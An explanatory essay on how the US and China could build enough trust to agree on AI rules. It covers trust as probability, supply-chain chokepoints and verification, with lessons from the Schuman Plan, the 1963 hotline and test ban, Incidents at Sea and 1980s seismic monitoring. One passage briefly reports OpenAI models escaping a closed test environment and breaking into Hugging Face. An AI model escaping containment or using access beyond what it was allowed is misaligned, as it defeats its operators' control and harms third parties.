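# Building trust between major economies for agreements on AI

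## What an AI agreement between rivals needs, and what trust means here

An AI agreement between rivals is a bargain in which governments that compete for power accept common rules on how they build, test or use artificial intelligence. The two that matter most are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading AI models. Until recently they had agreed on very little. In September 2026 they decided to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, described a second step, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in its 2026 documents. Most researchers keep the word for systems that would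 far outperform people.)

Each side could gain from common rules, but each fears that the other would sign them, secretly break them and gain an advantage. So an agreement needs a danger that both want to avoid, a way to check compliance, and enough trust to cover what the checks miss.

### What governments could agree on

The agreement that requires the least of each side is a promise to warn the other. Suppose an AI system escapes its operators' control in one country and starts breaking into computers in another. An incident channel, an agreed line for reporting such events, lets the first government explain what happened before the second concludes that it is under attack. Common testing requires a little more. Officials on both sides run the same tests on new models, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, and compare results. An easily overlooked risk is that a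 good test for a dangerous skill can reveal something about how to build that skill.

Military limits go further. Two governments might promise to leave the decision to fire a nuclear weapon to humans, or to keep AI agents out of each other's command networks. Limits on training, the long computation that produces a model, go furthest. Training needs compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), which is easier to count than software because it is bulky and expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such measures in stages. First, senior AI and cybersecurity officials in Washington and Beijing would get secure lines to each other, and the two governments would give notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size. In later stages, they would ban training above a strict threshold,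 monitor the production and use of chips, and restrict some research.

Cheating does more harm to the other side as agreements become more demanding. A government whose rival fails to use a hotline is roughly where it was before the hotline existed, but one that stops training AI models while its rival continues in secret may lose a lead it never regains.

Rivals have reason to seek an agreement because some dangers threaten both. Criminals or terrorists could use a capable model against either country. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research consultancy Rhodium Group, gives the example of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The study forecast that China would have a comparable model within months. It also mentions an actual loss of control, in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment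 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A similar incident could cause accidental escalation. If the target had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the cause was runaway software or an American attack.

Rhodium Group thinks that fear of such attacks is nudging both governments towards common rules on releasing the most powerful models, though the same capabilities have also strengthened calls for tighter controls on China. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats large enough to bring deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between Washington and Moscow. It adds that states may still refuse to cooperate unless they can verify that others comply. These precedents are somewhat encouraging, but there are only two, and in both the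 cooperation followed a shock, whereas the hope with AI is to agree before one.

### Who controls which part of AI production

A country's bargaining power depends on what it holds, and no country holds everything. The United States has by far the most compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that chips from the Californian company Nvidia account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. It also counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

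Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China had 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). To print the finest circuits, chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project a pattern onto silicon with light of very short wavelength. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes the Dutch company as the world's only manufacturer of these machines.

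AI chips also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed them data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85% of that market, according to Rhodium Group, and the American firm Micron has the rest. Each of these stages of the supply chain is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off. The United States already bans sales of this memory to China, and Epoch AI estimates that without foreign supplies Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

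The chokepoints that China controls are in materials. Several of the 17 rare earth elements go into the permanent magnets in motors, robots and chipmaking tools. China mines around 60% of the rare earths for magnets and makes almost 95% of the magnets, according to *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (April 2026) from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. China's share of refining, the step in between, fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (July 2026).

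China also made 40% of the world's older-generation chips in 2025, the kind that run cars and industrial machinery, according to Rhodium Group. The same study calculates that by 2030 China will have enough electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres if they use American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so with Huawei hardware the same electricity would provide the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match American compute, but China doesn't have the chips to use it.

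Apart from ASML, Europe's strongest source of leverage is its market. The European Union has some 450 million people and can set conditions for both American models and Chinese devices. That matters a good deal to Beijing, because China benefits from its strengths in networks and devices only if its firms can sell abroad. Rhodium Group sees the decisive question as whether the United States and its partners, including Europe, will agree on standards that keep Chinese connected technology out. Chip-producing states also have leverage, because a limit on training that only Washington and Beijing signed would still depend on what companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands ship, and to whom.

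Governments dislike relying on a rival for essentials. De-risking reduces that dependence in selected goods and technologies while other trade continues. Decoupling is a broad separation of two economies. Governments are de-risking in rare earths. Public finance commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, and the IEA projects that the top supplier's share of rare-earth refining will fall to 70% by 2035 if new projects open on schedule. Meanwhile, trade across the Pacific continues in goods such as toys and soybeans. Decoupling would stop that trade too, and the damage would probably be uneven, at least in chips, where Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to supply shocks as the United States.

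The distinction is clear in principle but hard for a rival government to observe. Beijing cannot tell from a new American refinery whether it is insurance against a cut-off or a first step towards not needing China at all, after which Washington would no longer fear Chinese retaliation. Chinese chip factories raise the same doubt in Washington, and export controls since 2018 have deepened it on both sides.

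### Trust as a probability

The political scientist Andrew Kydd defined trust in 2005 as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate in return than take advantage of a partner who cooperates, in a passage that Wheeler (2008) quotes and criticises. Beliefs come in degrees, so it makes sense to think of trust as one state's estimate of the probability that another would rather keep a bargain than exploit it. A state is security-seeking if it really prefers mutual cooperation, and exploitative if it would rather cheat a cooperating partner. Outsiders see only what a state does, so they can trust it too much or too little.

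Trust in this sense has little to do with friendship. Many good friends cannot be relied on to repay a loan, while divorced parents who dislike each other intensely may each be sure that the other will collect the children on Friday, because both want the arrangement to last.

Verification, as distinct from trust, means checking by inspection, sensors or records whether a state keeps an agreement. An inspector can report that a data centre stood idle on Tuesday, but a rival needs trust to judge what the government would do with a second data centre that no inspector knew about. Each can partly substitute for the other, since with good checks a state has to assume less about what its rival wants.

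Wheeler, a scholar of international politics, thinks Kydd's definition of trust leaves out too much. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who distinguished predicting that someone won't harm us, as we do with an airline pilot, from expecting them to do what is right. A purely self-interested partner keeps a promise only until a better option appears, so on this view a belief about that partner's interests hardly counts as trust. That seems right about marriages and perhaps alliances. For rivals, it is more useful as a warning that if a bargain rests only on interests, each side has to reassess whether the other will keep its promise whenever those interests change, and a single new AI model could change them.

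Two states can fail to cooperate even when both would keep their word. For example, countries A and B each have a company about to start a very large training run, and experts in both think that nobody may be able to control the resulting model. Both governments are security-seeking. Each would most like both to slow down and would least like to slow down alone. If they knew this about each other, both would slow down.

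But A's officials don't know it. They see B finishing a new data centre, which B is building in case A cheats, and they take it as a sign that B means to race. So A tells its company to go ahead. B sees A's run begin and concludes that it was right to build the data centre. Both countries are now training models that neither wanted, and each has more reason to distrust the other.

This is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so even states with no hostile aims compete. Wheeler (2007) points out in *Psychology meets international politics* that the opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a government that decides to trust may suffer severe harm if the other side betrays it. How high A's estimate must be before slowing down makes sense depends on how bad each mistake would be, and formal models of trust show how to calculate this threshold.

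The split of AI chips between rivals also affects what each needs from an agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical American company whose AI can do almost all remote work, in a world where the United States has about 80% of AI chips. China, afraid of what comes next, threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to a deal in which most of the monitoring is of the United States, because China has too little compute to need much monitoring. The scenario illustrates that the leading state has more to open to inspection and its rival has more to fear from a secret training run.

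### Why willing states miss agreements

Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, asked why the United States and the Soviet Union so often failed to reach agreements during the Cold War when they wanted the same thing. She defined a missed opportunity as one where both sides would have preferred at least one possible outcome to no agreement.

Some realists, scholars who see world politics as a contest for power, would say that the superpowers wanted incompatible things. More moderate realists blame the uncertainty that comes with having no authority above states, and think cooperation can work if each side makes its cooperation conditional on the other's. Larson argues that policy-makers often also misjudge an opponent's motives, for reasons social psychology can explain, and that once they distrust the opponent they dismiss its cooperative signals and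 proposals. Domestic politics can make this worse, because an enemy abroad helps leaders justify their rule or their foreign policy at home.

Her book *Anatomy of Mistrust* examines five possible turning points in Soviet-American relations and finds, according to a summary by the bookseller Menrva Books, that the two sides' goals were often complementary. To show that a chance was missed, one has to show that the other side would have kept the deal, because a leader who rejects a friendly gesture from an exploitative state is right to distrust it. This is difficult to show because nobody can rerun the Cold War.

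The remedy in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* does not require states to judge each other's good faith correctly at the start. They can make a series of small agreements, each of which tests the other's good faith with little to lose if the other cheats, or they can make unilateral concessions as part of a consistent policy. A and B might begin by telling each other when large training runs will start. If B's notices prove accurate, A can raise its estimate of B's good faith a little and try an agreement whose failure would do more harm.

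Notices of that sort are confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, a hotline or an exchange of data that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may have. The incident channel of September 2026 is another, and ABC News reported that the two governments also agreed to accelerate work on military crisis communications. Rivals can accept such measures early because they require little of either side, but an exploitative state would accept them for the same reason, so they are weak evidence of a state's intentions.

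A costly signal is better evidence, because it is a step that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by taking. Opening one's largest data centres to foreign inspectors might qualify. Reassurance means using such signals to persuade a rival that one does not intend to exploit it. Where governments are not ready to talk officially, experts from the rival countries can hold unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogue, often with their governments' knowledge. These talks let people try out an idea before any minister has to defend it.

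## 1950 to 1979: shared industry, hotlines and reciprocal steps

### Coal and steel under a common authority

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and West German coal and steel production under a common authority that other European countries could join. Armies needed coal and steel for guns, tanks and ammunition, so under this arrangement neither country could arm for war without the other finding out. Schuman said this would make war between them "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined, and in April 1951 the six governments signed the treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community.

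The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951, online in the CVCE historical archive) set up a High Authority of nine members, no more than two from any one country. Members could not take instructions from any government. They made binding decisions by majority vote, so the High Authority could overrule the French government about French steelworks.

The High Authority also had the right to gather whatever information its work required and to have the figures checked. It could fine a company that evaded its duty to provide information, or knowingly gave false information, up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the violation continued. In return, the High Authority had to protect trade secrets, and a company harmed by a leak could sue. The High Authority could also require companies to submit their investment plans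 in advance, so it could learn of a large new steelworks before anyone built it.

The High Authority's power to decide was narrower. It could not forbid a new steelworks outright, but if a project depended on subsidies that the treaty banned, it could restrict the company to using its own money. In a slump, it could impose production quotas only with the agreement of the Council, which was made up of ministers from the six governments. In a serious shortage, the Council shared out coal and steel by unanimous vote. If the ministers could not agree, the High Authority divided the supply among the countries, regardless of where it came from. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an independent office that could read the order books of chipmakers in America, Taiwan and China, learn of each big data centre before construction began and decide who got chips in a shortage.

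Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to accept such an office, and France and West Germany accepted theirs in unusual conditions. West Germany did not control its own heavy industry. CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr* describes the body that the Western Allies set up in 1949 to divide the output of the Ruhr, the main German coal and steel region, between German consumers and export. The United States, Britain and France had three votes each, and a British officer represented Germany. A separate Military Security Board oversaw German disarmament. Most Germans resented the arrangement. Konrad Adenauer, the first West German chancellor, wanted it extended to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg industries, with Germany as an equal member, and he saw the new Community as a gain in freedom. France had found that its American and British partners would not let it restrict the Ruhr's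 industry indefinitely, so it was giving up control that it expected to lose.

The United States also backed the bargain. Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity* recounts that German steel cartels were an obstacle to the plan, and that John McCloy, the American high commissioner in Germany, hired the lawyer Robert Bowie to deal with them. American troops in Germany protected France against both the Soviet Union and a German revival. In *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, Acheson (1950), the American secretary of state, passed on an informant's view that the plan was meant to remove French fear of German aggression, and that France would then have no reason to oppose German rearmament.

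In October 1950, under American pressure to rearm West Germany, the French government proposed a European Defence Community modelled on the coal and steel plan (Dwan, 1996, *An Uncommon Community*). The six governments signed a treaty for it, but the French parliament refused to ratify it in 1954. Sharing control of steel had not produced enough trust for France and West Germany to share an army, even though they had a common protector and a common enemy, which the United States and China do not have.

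### Osgood's proposal

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension between rivals with no protector. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One government announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own. The next step can be larger if the rival responds. If it doesn't, the first government continues for a time anyway, because a suspicious rival is likely to take a single friendly act for a trick. The first government keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough other forces to defend itself throughout.

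Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that each step must be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. Osgood gave examples in a talk to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard, reported in the Harvard Crimson as *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961). They included withdrawing from some foreign bases and making America's early warning system work in both directions, so that the Soviet Union could see that no first strike was coming. He thought that even minor gestures had an effect. Earlier that year, after the Soviet Union released the crew of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights had stopped, newspaper editorials in both countries began to describe the other side differently.

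The weakness of Osgood's method is that an exploitative state can also safely take small, reversible steps, just as it can safely agree to a hotline. The method therefore depends on the steps accumulating. A leader who keeps making public concessions without getting anything in return faces a growing political risk at home, and a leader who is only pretending to cooperate may not want to take that risk.

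Bowen (2021) offers some support for this in *Getting Your Message Across*, which examines how American officials judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. He argues that the officials gave less weight to what the Soviet state gave up than to whether its leaders had endangered their own positions by going against the army or other parts of the elite. By his account, the Americans misjudged four of the nine, including the Soviet arms control offer of May 1955 and the treaty under which Soviet troops left Austria that year. A rival's intentions are hard to judge even for people who meet its representatives every day. In March 1972 Nixon and his chief arms negotiator, trying to work out whether the Soviet delegation was serious, discussed the fact that its members were drinking less. Later formal models of reassurance assume that states interpret each other's behavior in a much more orderly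 way.

### June to November 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and said that both sides had "a mutually deep interest in a just and genuine peace". The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that he also announced that high-level talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban would soon begin in Moscow. He then promised unilaterally that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

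Soviet newspapers printed Kennedy's speech in full. The Soviet Union had been holding up a UN observer mission to Yemen, and Western diplomats did not know how far it would push its objections, according to *Russian Proposals On Peace-Keeping*, a newspaper report of 12 June. On 11 June, within a day of the speech, the Soviet Union made a first concession by abstaining in the Security Council and letting the mission go ahead. The United States then dropped its objection to giving Hungary's delegation full standing at the UN. Within the week the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had welcomed the speech and said that his country was ending production of strategic bombers.

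On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up a hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, when either side might have started a war by mistake. The hotline was a pair of teletype links, with no telephone. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages left time for careful translation and reduced the risk of misreading a tone of voice. The hotline came into service on 30 August, and the two governments first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

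The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July 1963 and signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and Washington and Moscow could not agree how many inspections to allow on Soviet soil. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves, and that nobody has a comparable way to establish in advance what harm an AI system might do. Limits on AI training would have to rely on whatever detectable signs a large data centre gives off.

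Kennedy remained wary. A U.S. State Department list of documents from that June includes decisions from a meeting on the 18th about preparing for American tests, including atmospheric tests overseas. It also includes a message of the 21st in which Kennedy told the British prime minister about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs. According to Realtime1960s's summary of his press conference on 1 August, Kennedy said that the United States would continue to test underground. Both superpowers did so for decades and set off more bombs after the treaty than before it. The treaty therefore did little to slow the arms race, but it ended most of the radioactive fallout.

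In September Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the moon, and in October he approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union. The exchange of gestures slowed after that, and he was assassinated in November.

In "The Kennedy Experiment", the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a rough test of ideas like Osgood's. One side made a conciliatory gesture, the other answered with one of about the same size, and as tension fell they could negotiate about larger things. Etzioni thought the American government stopped the process because officials worried that public hopes were too high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election was coming. Bunn also thinks the method worked, and he counts steps that Etzioni missed because they came under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson. His list of reciprocal moves includes cuts in defence budgets, troops in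 Central Europe and the production of material for nuclear weapons.

But the missile crisis may explain most of this without GRIT. Both leaders had just come close to nuclear war and had good reason to make another crisis less dangerous. Voters also disliked fallout from nuclear tests, and neither superpower wanted China to have the bomb. Moscow's relations with Beijing were worsening, and at the same press conference Kennedy called China a potential menace worse than any since the Second World War. The order of events also counts against Etzioni's account. Moscow had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, and Kennedy could announce the test-ban talks on 10 June only because Khrushchev had already agreed to hold them.

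The shared interests do not explain everything, since they were just as strong the previous winter, when talks on a test ban stalled over inspections. Kennedy's speech and the quick replies probably made it easier for each government to settle for a partial ban, but it isn't possible to say how much easier from a single case with so many causes. One part of Osgood's method went untested because Moscow responded almost at once. Kennedy never had to decide how long to continue without a reply, but a government that slowed its AI training first might have to.

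### How two navies agreed to behave

By the late 1960s, the American and Soviet navies were following each other so closely that ships collided and aircraft made mock attacks. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of a history by the naval historian David Winkler, cites Winkler's count of some 250 hostile encounters. Earlier clashes had been deadlier, with more than 100 American and Soviet airmen killed in air duels between 1945 and 1960, according to a passage from Winkler in the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018). Those clashes became much rarer without any agreement, once American satellites could do the work of spy planes.

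In March 1968 the United States proposed talks with the Soviet Union on preventing naval incidents at sea. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972, during Nixon's visit to Moscow. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, ships manoeuvring near each other must use agreed international signals. They must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Each navy must usually give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, and a ship spying on another must keep a "safe distance".

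The two sides never defined that distance. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed figures, but the US Navy preferred general rules of good seamanship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two could return to the question, and a retired Russian admiral was still objecting to the lack of fixed figures in 2016. The Americans also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The agreement was purely a confidence-building measure, and the two sides could sign it early because they set aside their hardest disputes.

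The complaints procedure kept the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement going. A navy that thought the other had broken the rules told the other's naval attaché, so the matter stayed between the two navies, and delegations met once a year to review the incidents. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral Weinel ordered the American delegation to show no interest in secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the meeting opened. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and when Admiral Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel said that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The meeting led to a protocol that protected merchant ships from mock attacks. The United States and China set up their own consultations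 on maritime safety in 1998 (Federation of American Scientists, *Incidents at Sea Agreements*).

By Winkler's account, incidents became much less frequent over the next decade. In 1985 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said they were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The agreement may not have been the cause, because the Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets close together, ended in 1975.

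Lehman's 1983 account is more persuasive because it describes particular changes. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans, in turn, changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side complained. Later in 1983, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships obstructed the American and Japanese recovery operation. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. Most of this testimony comes from American officers who were proud of the arrangement. One of them, Captain Edward Melanson, thought the Soviet Navy valued it partly for status, because it let Soviet admirals deal directly with the US Navy.

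### The embargo and the end of détente

While these agreements were being signed, the United States and its allies were also trying to keep advanced technology out of Soviet hands. They coordinated this through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in Paris in 1950. Its members were most of the NATO countries and, from 1952, Japan. They kept common lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country was supposed to get the consent of all the others. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own law.

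The controls loosened and tightened with politics but never ended. In 1978, President Jimmy Carter blocked the sale of a Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS to protest the trials of dissidents. George Kennan, the diplomat who first argued for containing the Soviet Union, doubted that such controls achieved much. According to *Two Views of the World Scene*, a 1964 review, he thought they had mainly given the American public some satisfaction.

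A government can deny its rival technology and still reach arms agreements with it. The test ban, the naval rules and the first limits on nuclear missiles all came while the technology embargo was in force. This is only partly reassuring for AI. The embargo was already old when the talks of 1963 began, and the Soviet economy had never depended much on Western suppliers, so the controls were not a new grievance. They also covered different things from the treaties, which limited missiles that Moscow could build itself. An agreement on AI training would have to count the same chips that Washington withholds from China.

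Détente, the period of easier relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, peaked at the Moscow summit of 1972 and was over by the end of the decade. One reason is that the two governments had signed promises that they understood differently. In the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972 they agreed to show restraint and not to seek advantage at the other's expense, and a year later they promised to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated for Nixon, later doubted whether this second agreement had been worth the effort. Neither text settled whether a superpower could arm one side in an African civil war. Soviet leaders thought they could go on supporting revolutions, and they intervened alongside Cuban troops in Angola in 1975 and Ethiopia in 1977. Many Americans took this as proof that Moscow had never meant to keep its promises. The United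 States had not shown restraint either. The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage* mentions the US use of Chile's armed forces in 1973.

The arms limits left room for competition too. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles froze the number of launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. From 1976 the Soviet Union also deployed a new missile aimed at Western Europe. The economic side of détente failed even sooner. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. The Soviet Union responded by abandoning its trade agreement with the United States, which left it with less to lose from a quarrel.

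In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, the new treaty on nuclear missiles that he had signed in June, and cut back sales of grain and technology to the Soviet Union. The following April an American ship, the *Harlan County*, was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the Incidents at Sea rules six times in eight days. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly review, which was due in Moscow in May. According to Winkler, a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against this because a postponement might let the Soviet side claim that the agreement had lapsed, and because the review was the place to complain about violations. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy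 had not invaded Afghanistan.

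## 1980 to 1995: inspections between rivals

In the early 1980s, tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was at its highest since the Cuban missile crisis, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), by three physicists who took part in the events they describe. Soviet negotiators left the missile talks in Geneva in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. No agreement in force allowed either superpower to inspect military sites on the other's territory. By the summer of 1988, Soviet officers were counting missiles at American bases in West Germany, and American inspectors were living outside a missile factory near the Urals.

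### Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In late July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, at least until the end of the year. This was close to the kind of first step Osgood had recommended in 1962.

Reagan did not join the halt, whereas Kennedy's speech in 1963 had brought a Soviet concession within a day. Reagan said the United States still needed to carry out kinds of tests the Soviets had already done, according to The Press' *Moscow calls again for test pause* (1985). He invited Soviet observers to the Nevada test site instead, but Moscow did not accept. Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of March 1986, and then until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced that the halt was over. Gorbachev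 extended it again after the Chernobyl nuclear accident later that month, according to a timeline in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*.

By December 1986, Gorbachev's own officials wanted to end the moratorium. Seven of them, including the foreign minister and the head of the KGB, signed a secret memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986, Wilson Center Digital Archive). They wrote that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the halt and that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, so that Washington would be blamed for ending the halt, and to announce the decision at the end of the week, when Western media did their fullest analysis. The Soviet Union tested again on 26 February 1987, ending a halt of almost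 nineteen months.

The memo gives some support to Americans who dismissed the halt as propaganda. But its signatories also thought the halt harmed their country militarily, and because the memo was secret, they had little reason to exaggerate the harm to impress Washington. An exploitative state might have accepted the same harm for the same publicity, so the halt was modest evidence of good faith. Its more lasting effect was to raise the question of how anyone could verify it.

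### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In October 1985 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. The following May, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov obtained his government's approval within a week.

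*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an American export licence in little more than a week. On 9 July 1986 the two teams opened their first station in Kazakhstan. That same day the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party passed a resolution endorsing the project and telling the propaganda department to arrange an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and television pictures from a station (CPSU CC, 1986). By the end of August the teams had three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the test site near Semipalatinsk.

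The seismologists chose instruments that could record high frequencies, which help to separate explosions from earthquakes. In 1979 a Norwegian array had picked up a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test within about a minute of each other. The low-frequency recording shows mainly the earthquake, while the high-frequency one shows the bomb. The teams put their best instruments in boreholes up to 100 metres deep to escape surface noise.

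When the Soviet Union resumed testing, its government insisted on switching the stations off around each test. A military officer flew in a few days before, sealed the instruments and came back the day after. Because it was hard to get the staff back to each site, the stations were off about half the time. Cochran did not think this defeated their purpose, which was to show that such stations could detect secret tests. The shutdowns also had the odd benefit of giving an American environmental group advance notice of tests, which the Soviet Union had never announced before.

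The American government was less welcoming. It limited Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country and barred them from the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the measuring method it preferred. The Soviet government refused this condition, so the two teams met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples.

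The stations also helped with a dispute about whether the Soviet Union was violating the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each side's tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But the rock deep under the Kazakh site weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so a bomb of the same size looks bigger on distant seismometers. The stations in Kazakhstan could measure the difference by recording American tests in Nevada. Cochran reported that the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance.

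In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues attribute the vote partly to this display of Soviet openness. Winning over the Senate took six more years, and Congress imposed a halt in October 1992.

Velikhov arranged other visits, not all of which made the Soviet Union look good. In 1987 he took members of Congress to a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which Washington said violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The visitors found it unsuited to directing a battle against incoming missiles, which some Americans had feared was its purpose. It was an early-warning radar, but the treaty allowed those only on a country's borders. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down. A similar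 delegation found only low-powered lasers at a site in Kazakhstan that the Pentagon had described as part of a secret missile defence programme.

### Advance notice of military exercises

A large military exercise can hide preparations for an invasion. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, therefore asked for 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Over the next decade, compliance with its measures ranged "from spotty to non-existent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The same states met in Stockholm from January 1984 to write stronger rules. The Soviet Union preferred general declarations until late summer 1986, when it indicated it would accept inspections on its territory. The delegates stopped the conference clock to meet their 19 September deadline and finished three days later.

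The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* gives the rules. They applied from the Atlantic to the Urals:

- States had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite observers if it involved 17,000 troops.
- They had to announce an exercise of more than 40,000 troops in the previous year's calendar, and one of more than 75,000 a year earlier still.
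- A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other had to reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36. It could dispute their reasons but could not delay them.

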